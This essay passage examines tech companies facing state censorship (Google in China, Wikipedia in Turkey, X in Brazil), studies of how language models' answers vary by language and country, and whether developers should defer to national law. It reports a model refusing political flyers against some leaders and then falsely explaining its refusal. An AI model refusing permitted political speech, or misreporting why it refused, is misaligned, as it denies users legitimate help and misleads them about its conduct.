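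In 2018 leaks revealed that Google was building another censored search engine for China, called Project Dragonfly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it could answer "well over 99%" of queries and give people better information about cancer treatment (Meyer, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*). Hundreds of employees signed a letter against the project. In July 2019 a Google vice president told the Senate that the company had terminated it, but he gave no reason in the exchange published by Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019).

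In 2006 Google had similarly estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches. Such percentages make the loss look small because most searches are for things like the weather and football. A woman whose brother has been arrested may make only one political search in a year, and the filter would block it.

### Wikipedia in Turkey

In April 2017 Turkey demanded that the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia, remove two English-language pages that linked the Turkish state to terrorist groups in Syria. The foundation refused because it considered the pages "legally-protected free expression", and complained that officials had never explained which part was illegal, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The authorities lacked the technical means to block single pages, so they blocked all of Wikipedia.

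The foundation and some Turkish users took the case to Turkey's Constitutional Court, which ruled for the foundation in December 2019. In its summary, *Wikimedia Foundation Inc. and Others* (2020), the court criticised the lower courts for relying on harm to the state's reputation without showing any concrete threat to security. Almost all the sources the pages cited were still online. The block also had no end date and stopped people in Turkey from correcting the pages.

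Turkey restored access to Wikipedia in January 2020. By then, volunteer editors had rewritten the pages and removed many of the allegations, some of which they could not verify. Turkey therefore got part of what it had demanded, although the editors made the changes under their own standards.

The refusal left more than 80 million people without Wikipedia for over two and a half years. A foundation funded mainly by donations could endure the wait more easily than a company that sells advertising. Wikimedia also needed a national court willing to rule against the government. The Strasbourg court dismissed its separate application in 2022 because the Turkish judges had already remedied the violation. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR finds Wikimedia’s application against Turkey inadmissible* quotes the court as calling the delay lengthy but "not manifestly excessive".

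### X in Brazil

In January 2023 supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Justice Alexandre de Moraes later ordered X to block users linked to misinformation about the riot. X's owner, Elon Musk, called this censorship and refused. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office but kept the service running, and said Moraes had issued a secret order threatening its representative with arrest, according to Fortune (2024).

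Brazilian law requires such a representative, and X would not name a new one. On 30 August, Moraes suspended X throughout the country. Anyone who still used it faced fines of 8,900 dollars a day (Rosati and Carvalho, *Brazil judge bans Elon Musk's X*, 2024). A panel of five justices upheld the ban (International IDEA, *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil*, 2024).

X said it was not asking Brazil to adopt American free speech law. It complained that the judge "demands we break Brazil's own laws", as quoted in Global Voices' *What you need to know about the X (formerly Twitter) situation in Brazil* (2024), but the court that settles such questions had ruled against it. X then appointed a representative and took down accounts, according to LatinNews' *X to be brought back online in Brazil* (2024). It also paid a fine of 28.6 million reais, about 5.2 million dollars, as MercoPress' *De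 Moraes allows X back in Brazil* (2024) reports, and the service returned on 8 October.

It is hard to find a principle in X's conduct. Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil* cites an analysis in which X, under Musk, granted 83% of authoritarian governments' requests to remove content. Musk told the BBC that the company could not go beyond India's laws there.

Brazil's ban was also flawed, because millions of people who had posted nothing unlawful lost the service and faced fines over a dispute between the company and a judge. But X could end the ban by meeting known conditions, whereas Wikimedia was never told what was wrong with its pages.

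### Principle 23 and the Global Network Initiative

Under Principle 23 of the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should obey applicable law and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates. If the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles of those rights. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue, even in a country whose courts would not punish the company. Under the official commentary, a company should respect rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it did.

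The margin of appreciation affects whether a local censorship order conflicts with the Convention. If a national court orders a website to remove Marta's poster, and the Strasbourg court would uphold the order, the website can obey without acting against the Convention. An order that protects a president from ordinary insults, as in *Vedat Şorli*, does conflict with it. A Strasbourg ruling that upholds an order only because national judges were better placed to decide is less reassuring, because the right may require more than the Court enforced.

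The Global Network Initiative turns these ideas into rules for companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Member companies agree to assess the risks to users before entering a market. They also agree to ask governments to put demands in writing, read those demands narrowly, tell users about restrictions and go to court in suitable cases. Independent assessors periodically review how they do this. The rules favour narrow and open compliance, but neither they nor Principle 23 specifies when a company must leave.

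### What access alone achieves

The main argument for staying is that partial access is better than none. It is most convincing for information that no government objects to people having. In 2016 a Chinese student with cancer, Wei Zexi, died after paying for an ineffective treatment he had found through a promoted result on Baidu. A better search engine, even a censored one, might have helped him.

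One reply is that a filtered service can mislead people who do not know what is missing. Google's notices partly met this objection, though Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* points out that they gave no details of what the company had removed.

People may also not use the access they get. In "The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?" (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang described an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a random group 18 months of free access to software that bypasses the national filter. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

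Some students also received about four months of encouragement, including quizzes with rewards for answers they could find on those sites. They began to read foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped. They came to trust the government less and expect slower economic growth.

Google's redirect to Hong Kong probably did little for people who weren't already looking for censored news, so to that extent leaving google.cn achieved less than it seemed to. However, the students in Chen and Yang's experiment who were encouraged to read uncensored news stayed interested in it. Low demand among Chinese readers can therefore change, but a filtered service gives them little chance to develop an interest. The experiment also concerned news sites, which readers have to decide to visit, whereas a chatbot can mention a suppressed protest when someone asks about the history of a square. Uncensored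 answers might therefore reach more people than an uncensored connection does, although Chen and Yang did not test that.

### Complicity and the example to others

People who want a company to leave argue first that it does the censor's work by building the filter. Google's defenders could reply that Chinese internet providers were already filtering its results. That answers the charge that Google made censorship worse, but not the charge that it took part. A printer has a reason to refuse to pulp a banned book even if refusing might not save it. But a company that leaves to avoid taking part in censorship does so partly to the detriment of users, who lose the service.

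How much complicity should count depends on what the company has to do. Leaving out a link withholds information, while handing over an email account can put its owner in prison. The employees who opposed Dragonfly stressed this risk because Chinese law would have required access to user data.

In the same letter, Google employees (2018) warned that the project would make it harder to deny "other countries similar concessions". Google could answer that leaving also sets an example. Baidu's success after 2010 showed other governments that a country could manage without Google if it had a local substitute, though few had one. Google could also answer that it had removed links in Europe for years, but this answer is weaker, because obeying a German court order against a neo-Nazi site does not commit a company to hiding human rights groups.

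On these arguments, a company has a good case for staying where courts issue specific orders that it can appeal and disclose. The case for leaving is strongest where the company must guess what officials want, conceal what it removes or expose its users to arrest.

### Where AI developers do not offer their services

The large American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and their reasons differ from Google's in 2010.

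Some of the obstacles are legal. American sanctions restrict business with Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Since August 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreign developer could not lawfully launch one there without censoring it. Legal disputes can also be unrelated to censorship. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how it used personal data, then returned with clearer privacy information and an age check.

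Anthropic put more weight on security when it tightened its rules in September 2025. It barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that such companies might have to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use its models for military purposes or to train competing models.

OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries but does not give a reason for each omission. In June 2024, it told developers in China, which was not on the list, that it would start blocking their access to its models.

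Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said it was staying out of China because it refused to censor. OpenAI's localisation policy allows it to omit what local law forbids, so its absence should not count as a protest. A user in Shanghai lacks the service whatever the reason, but the reason determines what would bring it back. Ending compulsory filtering, for example, would have resolved Google's objection but not Anthropic's.

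### When local or open models fill the gap

A student in Shanghai who cannot use ChatGPT can ask DeepSeek or Qwen, two capable Chinese models, for help with chemistry or an explanation of a diagnosis. This weakens the case for offering a censored foreign chatbot in China, because censorship would remove the main thing it could add, which is answers that local chatbots may not give. A censored chatbot would be worth much more in a country with no good model in its own language.

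The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't withhold an answer in one country or withdraw the model from it, because the developer no longer controls the copies. A licence can deter a company, as when Meta refused European firms the right to use its Llama 4 models directly, but it doesn't stop a person who already has a copy.

A model that anyone can download may still give censored answers. If a developer trains a model to comply with Chinese law, someone who runs it in Nairobi may get the same omissions, though no Kenyan law requires them. Other people can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. This version was available to many users, most of whom could not have retrained the model themselves.

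If the foreign developer leaves Velland, people there can still ask an open model about the interior minister. Without a connection to the web, though, the model will have no information about a bribery case that began after its training ended.

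## How language models already answer differently by language and country

A developer can adapt a model to one country on purpose, as OpenAI plans to do, but models also answer differently by language and country when nobody intended it. Researchers have measured some of these differences, and their results are easy to misread because the differences can have four separate causes.

### Four causes and how to separate them

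Suppose Marta asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to draw a saint cheating at cards, and gets a sterner answer than a man in a neighbouring country does. The model may be responding to the language she wrote in, or to her apparent location if the service gives it the country of her internet address. It may also be responding to what she wrote, if she asked about her own country, where the law punishes insults to religion, or mentioned that she is Catholic.

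An experimenter can test the effects of language, location, the country asked about and the user's identity separately by changing one and keeping the other three fixed. To test language, she can send the same question in Greek and in English from one computer, without naming a country or describing the user. For location, she can send identical English text through servers in several countries. For the country asked about, she can change only its name in the question. For identity, she can add a sentence about who is asking.

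Many experiments do not separate the causes this cleanly. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) assumes that a question in Danish comes from a Dane, which is reasonable for Danish but would not be for English. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) avoids the problem by giving models each of 20 national roles in each of 20 languages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three models for ten countries, but could not isolate the effect of language for Nigeria because English is the official language there.

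Language can also lead a model to assume a location. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven American and Chinese models and found that the language used, English or Chinese, affected which country's institutions the answers assumed. A tenant in Chicago who asks about eviction in Chinese could therefore get an answer about the wrong country's law.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

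The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed recent test of how models' answers vary with the country asked about. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. The Board tested ten models, including one from Meta, but says Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the Board sent the models seven kinds of request. Two asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion of the authorities, and two for text that justified or joked about violence against them. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United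 Kingdom and the United States). The Board repeated each request five times and obtained 13,524 answers. Every request was in English, came from an internet address in Australia and did not describe the user.

The models refused 14% of the requests to criticise authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones, but they differed widely. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16% in the permissive places to 59% in the restrictive ones, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was nearly the same in both, at 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It refused four of five against President Erdoğan, once explaining that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country".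 That was untrue, since it wrote the flyers against Trump, and users should not trust a model's explanation of its own refusals.

The country made no significant difference to how often models refused to give an opinion or to write about violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive states. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the permissive states. The advice may be sensible, since a protester faces more danger in Riyadh than in Santiago.

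The same concern may explain some of the refusals to write the flyer. The request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could have inferred that the user was there and at risk, despite the Australian address. The flyer test therefore does not fully separate the country asked about from the user's location. The limerick test separates the two better because its request mentions no protest, and models refused it less often.

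The results also don't show that the speech laws caused the refusals. Taiwan is one of the five permissive places, yet Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four. Political sensitivity probably explains this better than law. (The report's table on Taiwan seems to list several other models' figures under the wrong names, but Claude Sonnet's figures match the report's text.) The size of the effect is also uncertain because the test covered only ten places. The Oversight Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive states as for the permissive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

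### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six connected studies to examine how the language of a question affects a model's answers, and proposed an explanation for their findings.

CulturaX is a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its nearly 190 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

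Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers looked for traces of the training data in the models' output. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects.

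To see whether commercial models show a similar pattern, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable one without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other subjects. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'".

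The difference also appeared with questions real users had written. The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

This is strong evidence that language matters, because the questions were otherwise the same. The evidence about the cause is weaker. People writing in Chinese might view China more favourably even without state control, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment addresses these problems best, since scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese text. However, those articles came at the end of the model's training, when new material has the most influence, and commercial training may work differently. Waight and colleagues accept that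 none of their studies is decisive alone.

The studies also used models that were old by the time the paper appeared, so Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current ones and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89, which indicates a very consistent relationship but doesn't measure the size of the differences. Other languages may be more exposed to state media than Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

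### Where the user is and who the user claims to be

Location has received much less attention. In *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, Mehmeti (2026) reports that her team asked three political questions in English from six Western Balkan countries. Answers from ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek were fairly stable across countries. Alice, a Russian chatbot, answered in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others. Because the team asked only three questions and her account includes no rates, it is hard to tell how much of the smaller variation was due to chance.

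In most research on identity, researchers tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gave a system called JEV Saudi and American personas in both Arabic and English. Without a persona, the system's answers were closer to the American personas' answers than to the Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and set-up, so switching to Arabic did not make its default answers Saudi.

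However, a model playing a Saudi may voice opinions that it would not recommend to a Saudi user. The earlier finding that DeepSeek's model gave strong conservatives an anti-abortion answer is more relevant to how models answer users, because the model in that study was told about the user's politics and not asked to imitate the user.

### Abortion, homosexuality and euthanasia

Researchers also have to distinguish between asking a model what people in a country believe and asking it what is right. A model can predict a country's views accurately without giving those views as its own answer. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested predictions of what people believe. For example, it asked models what share of adults in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" for homosexuality, and separately for abortion. Models represented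 differences between countries better than changes over time. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with international surveys on abortion, homosexuality and euthanasia, and found that newer models such as GPT-4o matched the surveys much better than older ones.

In "LLMs and Cultural Values" (2026), Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction brought the answers closer to local survey results than the language did. Adding the local language to the instruction gave no further improvement. Overall, the models' answers remained closest to values typical of a few countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States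 and Japan.

Asking a model a question in a country's language does not reliably produce the opinions of the people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in several languages and found that the models' judgments changed with the language but had few consistent links to the moral values of its speakers.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) found a clearer effect with 1,623 Arabic prompts. A scoring model rated how well each answer suited Arab culture, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 when asked in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. One smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored higher in English. The ratings depend on the scoring model's standard of what is appropriate, so they do not show agreement with public opinion.

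Some current models' answers vary very little by language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote on questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, but a model from the French company Mistral did so on only 50%. The Mistral model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers. All the questions were about Switzerland, so the language they were asked in was not a good reason to vote differently. GPT-5.4's results suggest that developers can largely remove such differences.

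Researchers have less survey data to compare with models' answers on blasphemy. The World Values Survey, which many of these studies rely on, includes questions on whether abortion, homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable, but none on whether mocking religion is. To find out whether a model's answer about Marta's poster matched opinion in her country, a researcher would have to run a survey first.

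### Measuring the distance from a survey

In "Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic collected 2,556 questions from international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They compared how a model and the people of each country spread their answers over the options, using a common measure of agreement, one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0, when the model and the public never choose the same option, to 1, when their answers are spread identically.

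Suppose a country divides evenly on whether euthanasia should be legal, while a model answers yes 90% of the time. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Average the two sets of answers, which gives 70% yes and 30% no.
2. Measure how far each set is from that average. For the country this is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126. For the model it is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168.
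3. Take the mean of these two numbers, 0.147, and then its square root, 0.383. This is the Jensen-Shannon distance.
4. Subtract it from 1, which gives a similarity of about 0.62.

In a neighbouring country where 80% answer yes, the same model would score about 0.88, so it is closer to opinion there.

The measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 and a model always rates it 9, the similarity is 0, the same as if the model had always rated it 1. A high score can also be misleading, because a model and a public can give the same answers for different reasons. A model could also score a perfect 1 in the divided country by answering yes to half its users and no to the other half, but this would not help any of them think about euthanasia.

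### Forced choices, translation and chance

Many experiments force a model to make a choice it would avoid in ordinary use. The Board told models that it needed "a yes or no answer". In an example from *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Claude had a "neutral" option on abortion and chose it. If a model leans one way only when it has no neutral option, the result is weak evidence of what users normally see.

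Translation is another problem, because a phrase such as "never justifiable" may sound harsher in one language than in another. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three bilingual reviewers for each language checked 100 questions translated into Arabic, Persian or Turkish. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* relied on Google Translate for its English and Chinese prompts, but people checked whether translating the answers back into Arabic distorted the scores.

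A model may also answer the same question differently by chance. *Calibrated to Whom?* repeated each prompt 30 times and found that the most probable option stayed the same throughout for 83–89% of the prompts. A study that asks once in each language could mistake this random variation for an effect of language. *Multilingual != Multicultural* found that models were less consistent than repeated samples of human survey answers, particularly outside English.

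Companies also update their models every few months, so any figure for a single model may soon be out of date. The effect of Chinese on answers about China is among the firmer results because it appeared with human judges, with real users' questions and again in newer models. The findings on moral questions are less settled. They support the claim that language can change an answer, but not that it generally brings the answer closer to local opinion.

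### Differences that no parliament chose

Even if a model's Turkish-language answers about homosexuality matched a Turkish survey almost perfectly, the model would not be deferring to Turkey as the Court defers to states. The Court defers to a decision that a parliament, a ministry or a national court has made and can defend. No Turkish institution decided what the model should say, and a Turkish speaker in Berlin would get the same answers. The company could also change those answers in its next update without anyone in Turkey voting on the change.

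The match would not show that the model was following the Turkish people's own judgment, because a government that controls the press can influence both the survey and the model's training text. Even an accurate picture of majority opinion may include prejudice.

The refusals to criticise President Erdoğan are even further from deference. The ruling in *Vedat Şorli* implies that Turkey has no latitude to punish ordinary political criticism of him, so a model that refuses to write a flyer criticising him for someone in Australia cannot be deferring to a choice the Court left to Turkey.

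## Whether the reasons for deference apply to an AI system

A developer could choose to defer to states by looking up what each has decided about blasphemy, erotica or abortion and training its model to follow that decision. A model that answers Turkish speakers differently by accident isn't deferring to Turkey. The best argument for a policy of deference is based on the Court's own reasons for leaving states room to decide.

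### The transfer argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some questions, the Court lets each state choose its own answer.
2. It has good reasons for this: a right can permit several answers, parliaments answer to voters, national authorities know local conditions, and an international court has limited powers.
3. These reasons apply equally to the developer of an AI system that people use in many states.
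4. The developer should therefore make its model follow the choice of the state where the user is.

Letsas would dispute parts of the second premise, but we can assume it is true and test the third on assisted dying, which a few European states allow and most forbid. In *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024), a lawyer with a fatal nerve disease complained that Hungary would punish anyone who helped him die, even abroad. The Court gave Hungary considerable latitude and found no violation, by six votes to one.

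The first reason, that several answers respect the right, applies to a developer as well as to a court. If the right to private life is compatible with both Hungary's ban and Switzerland's permissive law, a model can explain or even recommend either approach without opposing human rights. But this reason would also allow the developer to follow Swiss law in Budapest, so the developer needs another reason to prefer the local choice.

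Democracy may be one reason for an AI system to defer. Hungarians can vote for a parliament that would change their law on assisted dying, and they never gave a company in San Francisco any say in it. The company therefore has a good reason not to help people break that law. But the Hungarian parliament decided only who may help a person die. If no law covers what a chatbot may tell a dying man's daughter, there is no democratic decision for it to follow. This reason is also weak in a country without free elections, even where there is a law.

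A developer has more reason than the Court to defer to states because of their local knowledge. The Court has a judge from every member state and hears arguments from both sides, whereas a developer may employ nobody who has worked in a Hungarian hospital. It should ask people who have, but it need not then adopt the government's policy, just as the foundation with schools in Padua and Lyon need not. A health ministry knows what care most patients receive, but the developer's model can also ask the daughter who is using it what her father has said he wants.

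The reasons for deference that come from an international court's limits hardly apply to an AI system. The European Court of Human Rights can defer partly because national judges have already examined the case, whereas nobody has examined a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. Like the Court, a developer may want to avoid a confrontation with a government, which could block its service, but that is a commercial reason to comply and not evidence that the restriction is right.

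The conclusion would not follow even if all four reasons applied. When the Court defers to a state, it lets the state's decision stand, but it doesn't help enforce it by collecting Marta's fine. A developer that makes its model refuse a request enforces the restriction itself. Similarly, a school librarian may think it is not her place to overrule parents who ban a novel at home, but that doesn't require her to take it off the library's shelves.

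The reasons human rights courts have for deferring to states therefore do not support a general rule that an AI system should defer too. They still give the developer reason to respect laws that a democratic parliament has actually passed and to consult people who know the country.

### Whose choice counts

The argument assumes that a country has made one choice, but a developer could defer to the legislature, the majority, the operator or the user.

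The legislature has the best claim to set binding limits because, unlike a majority in a survey, it has a procedure for deciding, and courts can review the result.

An operator has a different kind of authority, which is to decide what its own service offers. A Catholic hospital in Zurich can reasonably tell its chatbot not to discuss assisted dying, just as it can tell its receptionists not to. Patients can ask elsewhere if the chatbot tells them it won't discuss the subject. The hospital would need a much better reason to have the chatbot falsely say that assisted dying is illegal in Switzerland.

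Users have the best claim to deference on questions about their own lives. If a patient wants to hear only the religious arguments, the model can give her those. But her choice does not settle what she may do to someone else, so the model would have to treat a request for help putting pressure on her father differently.

These choices can conflict even when everyone acts reasonably. A Hungarian who lives in Zurich may use her employer's chatbot to ask, in Hungarian, about a parent in Budapest. Swiss law governs what the chatbot may tell her, but Hungarian law may govern what she can safely do next, so the chatbot has to explain both.

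### Whether platforms may claim or grant latitude

Scholars have debated a similar problem with social media. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged platforms to base their content rules on human rights law. A platform that did so might claim the same latitude as a state to set its own rules, or it might leave that latitude to states and follow their choices.

In "But Facebook's Not a Country" (2020), Susan Benesch, who studies speech that leads to violence, supports using human rights law but thinks someone must first work out which parts suit a company. For example, the Covenant lets states restrict speech to protect national security, which a company doesn't have. The same reasoning counts against a company that claims a margin of appreciation, because it lacks a parliament's mandate and a government's local knowledge.

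The law professor Evelyn Douek is more sceptical. In "The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation" (2021), she argues that human rights law leaves many hard questions about speech open, so companies can use its language to make their own preferences look legitimate. The latitude courts give states makes this easier, since a platform can cite *İ.A.* to justify removing an insult to Muhammad or the Human Rights Committee to justify keeping it.

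The kind of careful interpretation Benesch proposes would rule out some excuses, such as a company's appeal to national security. But Douek is right that it can't produce a single answer where the Court deliberately allowed several. A company that picks one of those answers should admit that the choice is its own and give its reasons.

### Discretion in training and in Claude's constitution

For language models, some of the latitude belongs to the people and programs that compare answers during training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this alignment discretion, the margin these annotators have to decide which answer is better. The researchers took two public collections of answers that people had compared in pairs. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer in each pair was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty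 and protecting free speech.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs, so the annotator's choice determined which principle prevailed. Even when the principles agreed on an answer, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in calling such choices arbitrary, because the annotators had not been working from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what some of the principles required. The finding about conflicts matters more here, since a developer that adds "respect local norms" to its list of principles will create new conflicts.

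Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but they give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. A company can reproduce an annotator's choice in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it. A written policy of deference would not remove annotators' discretion, because someone still has to decide whether a joke about a saint falls under the local rule. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that the principles a company writes down can differ significantly from those it enforces.

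Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, looks outside AI companies for better standards. Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, considers existing rights too imprecise for AI and proposes seven more specific ones, including a right of access to AI systems and a right not to be manipulated by them. Most of these could be limited under the test of legality, legitimate aim and proportionality. He wants democratic deliberation to decide their exact scope, and argues that a more democratic process gives private companies more reason to follow the result.

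This gives limited support to the democratic part of the transfer argument. Shany is describing how to develop shared international standards. His reasoning gives a company much less reason to follow a national ban that parliament passed without debate, and none to follow a custom nobody has voted on.

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, deals with contested questions more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, to use neutral terms, and generally not to volunteer its opinions, much like a professional who serves the public. It also wants Claude to avoid flattening the world's diversity and to respect existing institutions and ways of life. These aims conflict when a country's institutions forbid balanced information.

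In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues object that the January 2026 constitution never mentions human rights, although the earlier version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think human rights would have given Claude a common language across different legal systems. That would help with questions such as torture or discrimination, but less with assisted dying, because the Court has found the same right compatible with opposite laws.

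### Five rules a developer could adopt

A developer could have its AI system give the same answer everywhere. This can protect people whose own government treats them unjustly, and the developer doesn't have to guess where users are. But it may also spread the opinions of the developer's home country on questions where human rights permit several answers. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to defending such a rule by proposing universal human rights as shared values for AI research. The proposal supports a uniform answer about torture much better than one about assisted dying.

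An AI system could instead obey local law and add no restrictions of its own. Elon Musk defended this rule for Twitter in 2022, saying that free speech meant whatever matched the law and that people who wanted less of it could ask their governments for new laws. The rule is predictable, and users can usually read the law that limits them. It works badly when a law is unjust, such as one that imprisons people for insulting a president.

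A rule of obeying only the law also gives no guidance on questions the law doesn't address. *In Claude We Trust* (Shany, 2026) describes this problem in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models. Neither American nor international law clearly forbids mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances, so the condition left a large gap. The law leaves many more gaps in ordinary conversation. For example, few laws address how a chatbot should discuss the ethics of dying.

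Another option is to mirror local opinion. Yan Tao and colleagues recommend a mild version in "Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models" (2024). They found that telling a model to answer like a person from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's survey results for most of the countries they tested. This can correct a model that treats American or Dutch values as normal. But a model fitted to majority opinion also reproduces the majority's prejudices.

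The fourth rule is to describe the disagreement without taking a side, which is roughly Claude's default on contested questions of value. This leaves the decision to users, most of whom may not want the model to make it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But people may want more direct advice about a dying parent than about a ballot, and a neutral summary can be a way to avoid helping them. The rule does most harm if the model treats a settled fact, or the equal worth of a minority, as one side of a debate.

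The fifth is conditional deference, under which the developer follows a country's restriction only if:

- a valid law requires it;
- the law does not depend on prejudice against the people it affects;
- parliament or the courts genuinely considered the issue;
- the developer can apply the restriction narrowly;
- the user learns that something is missing and why.

This rule lets a developer respect a carefully considered law without restricting everything people there dislike. If a law binds the company but fails one of the conditions, the company still has to decide whether to comply, go to court or leave. The Global Network Initiative's members already accept parts of conditional deference. The rule's weakness is that applying each condition takes judgment, so a company that wants to keep a large market can persuade itself that the government has met them all.

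### A question from Zurich, Budapest and Melbourne

Suppose a woman's father has motor neurone disease and has told her he wants help to die. She asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong and what he can lawfully do. They might live in Zurich, Budapest or Melbourne.

Swiss law punishes people who assist a suicide only if they act from selfish motives, and several organisations provide assistance openly. In Hungary, anyone who helps risks up to five years in prison. The Australian state of Victoria has run a voluntary assisted dying scheme since 2019, but a 2005 federal law forbids people to use the phone or internet to counsel suicide or give instructions for it. In 2023 the Federal Court of Australia held that "suicide" in that law includes assisted dying under the state schemes, so doctors risked prosecution if they discussed some of the details by video call.

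The table shows what each rule would produce, assuming for the first rule that the developer believes assisted dying is acceptable with proper safeguards.

| Rule | Zurich | Budapest | Melbourne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
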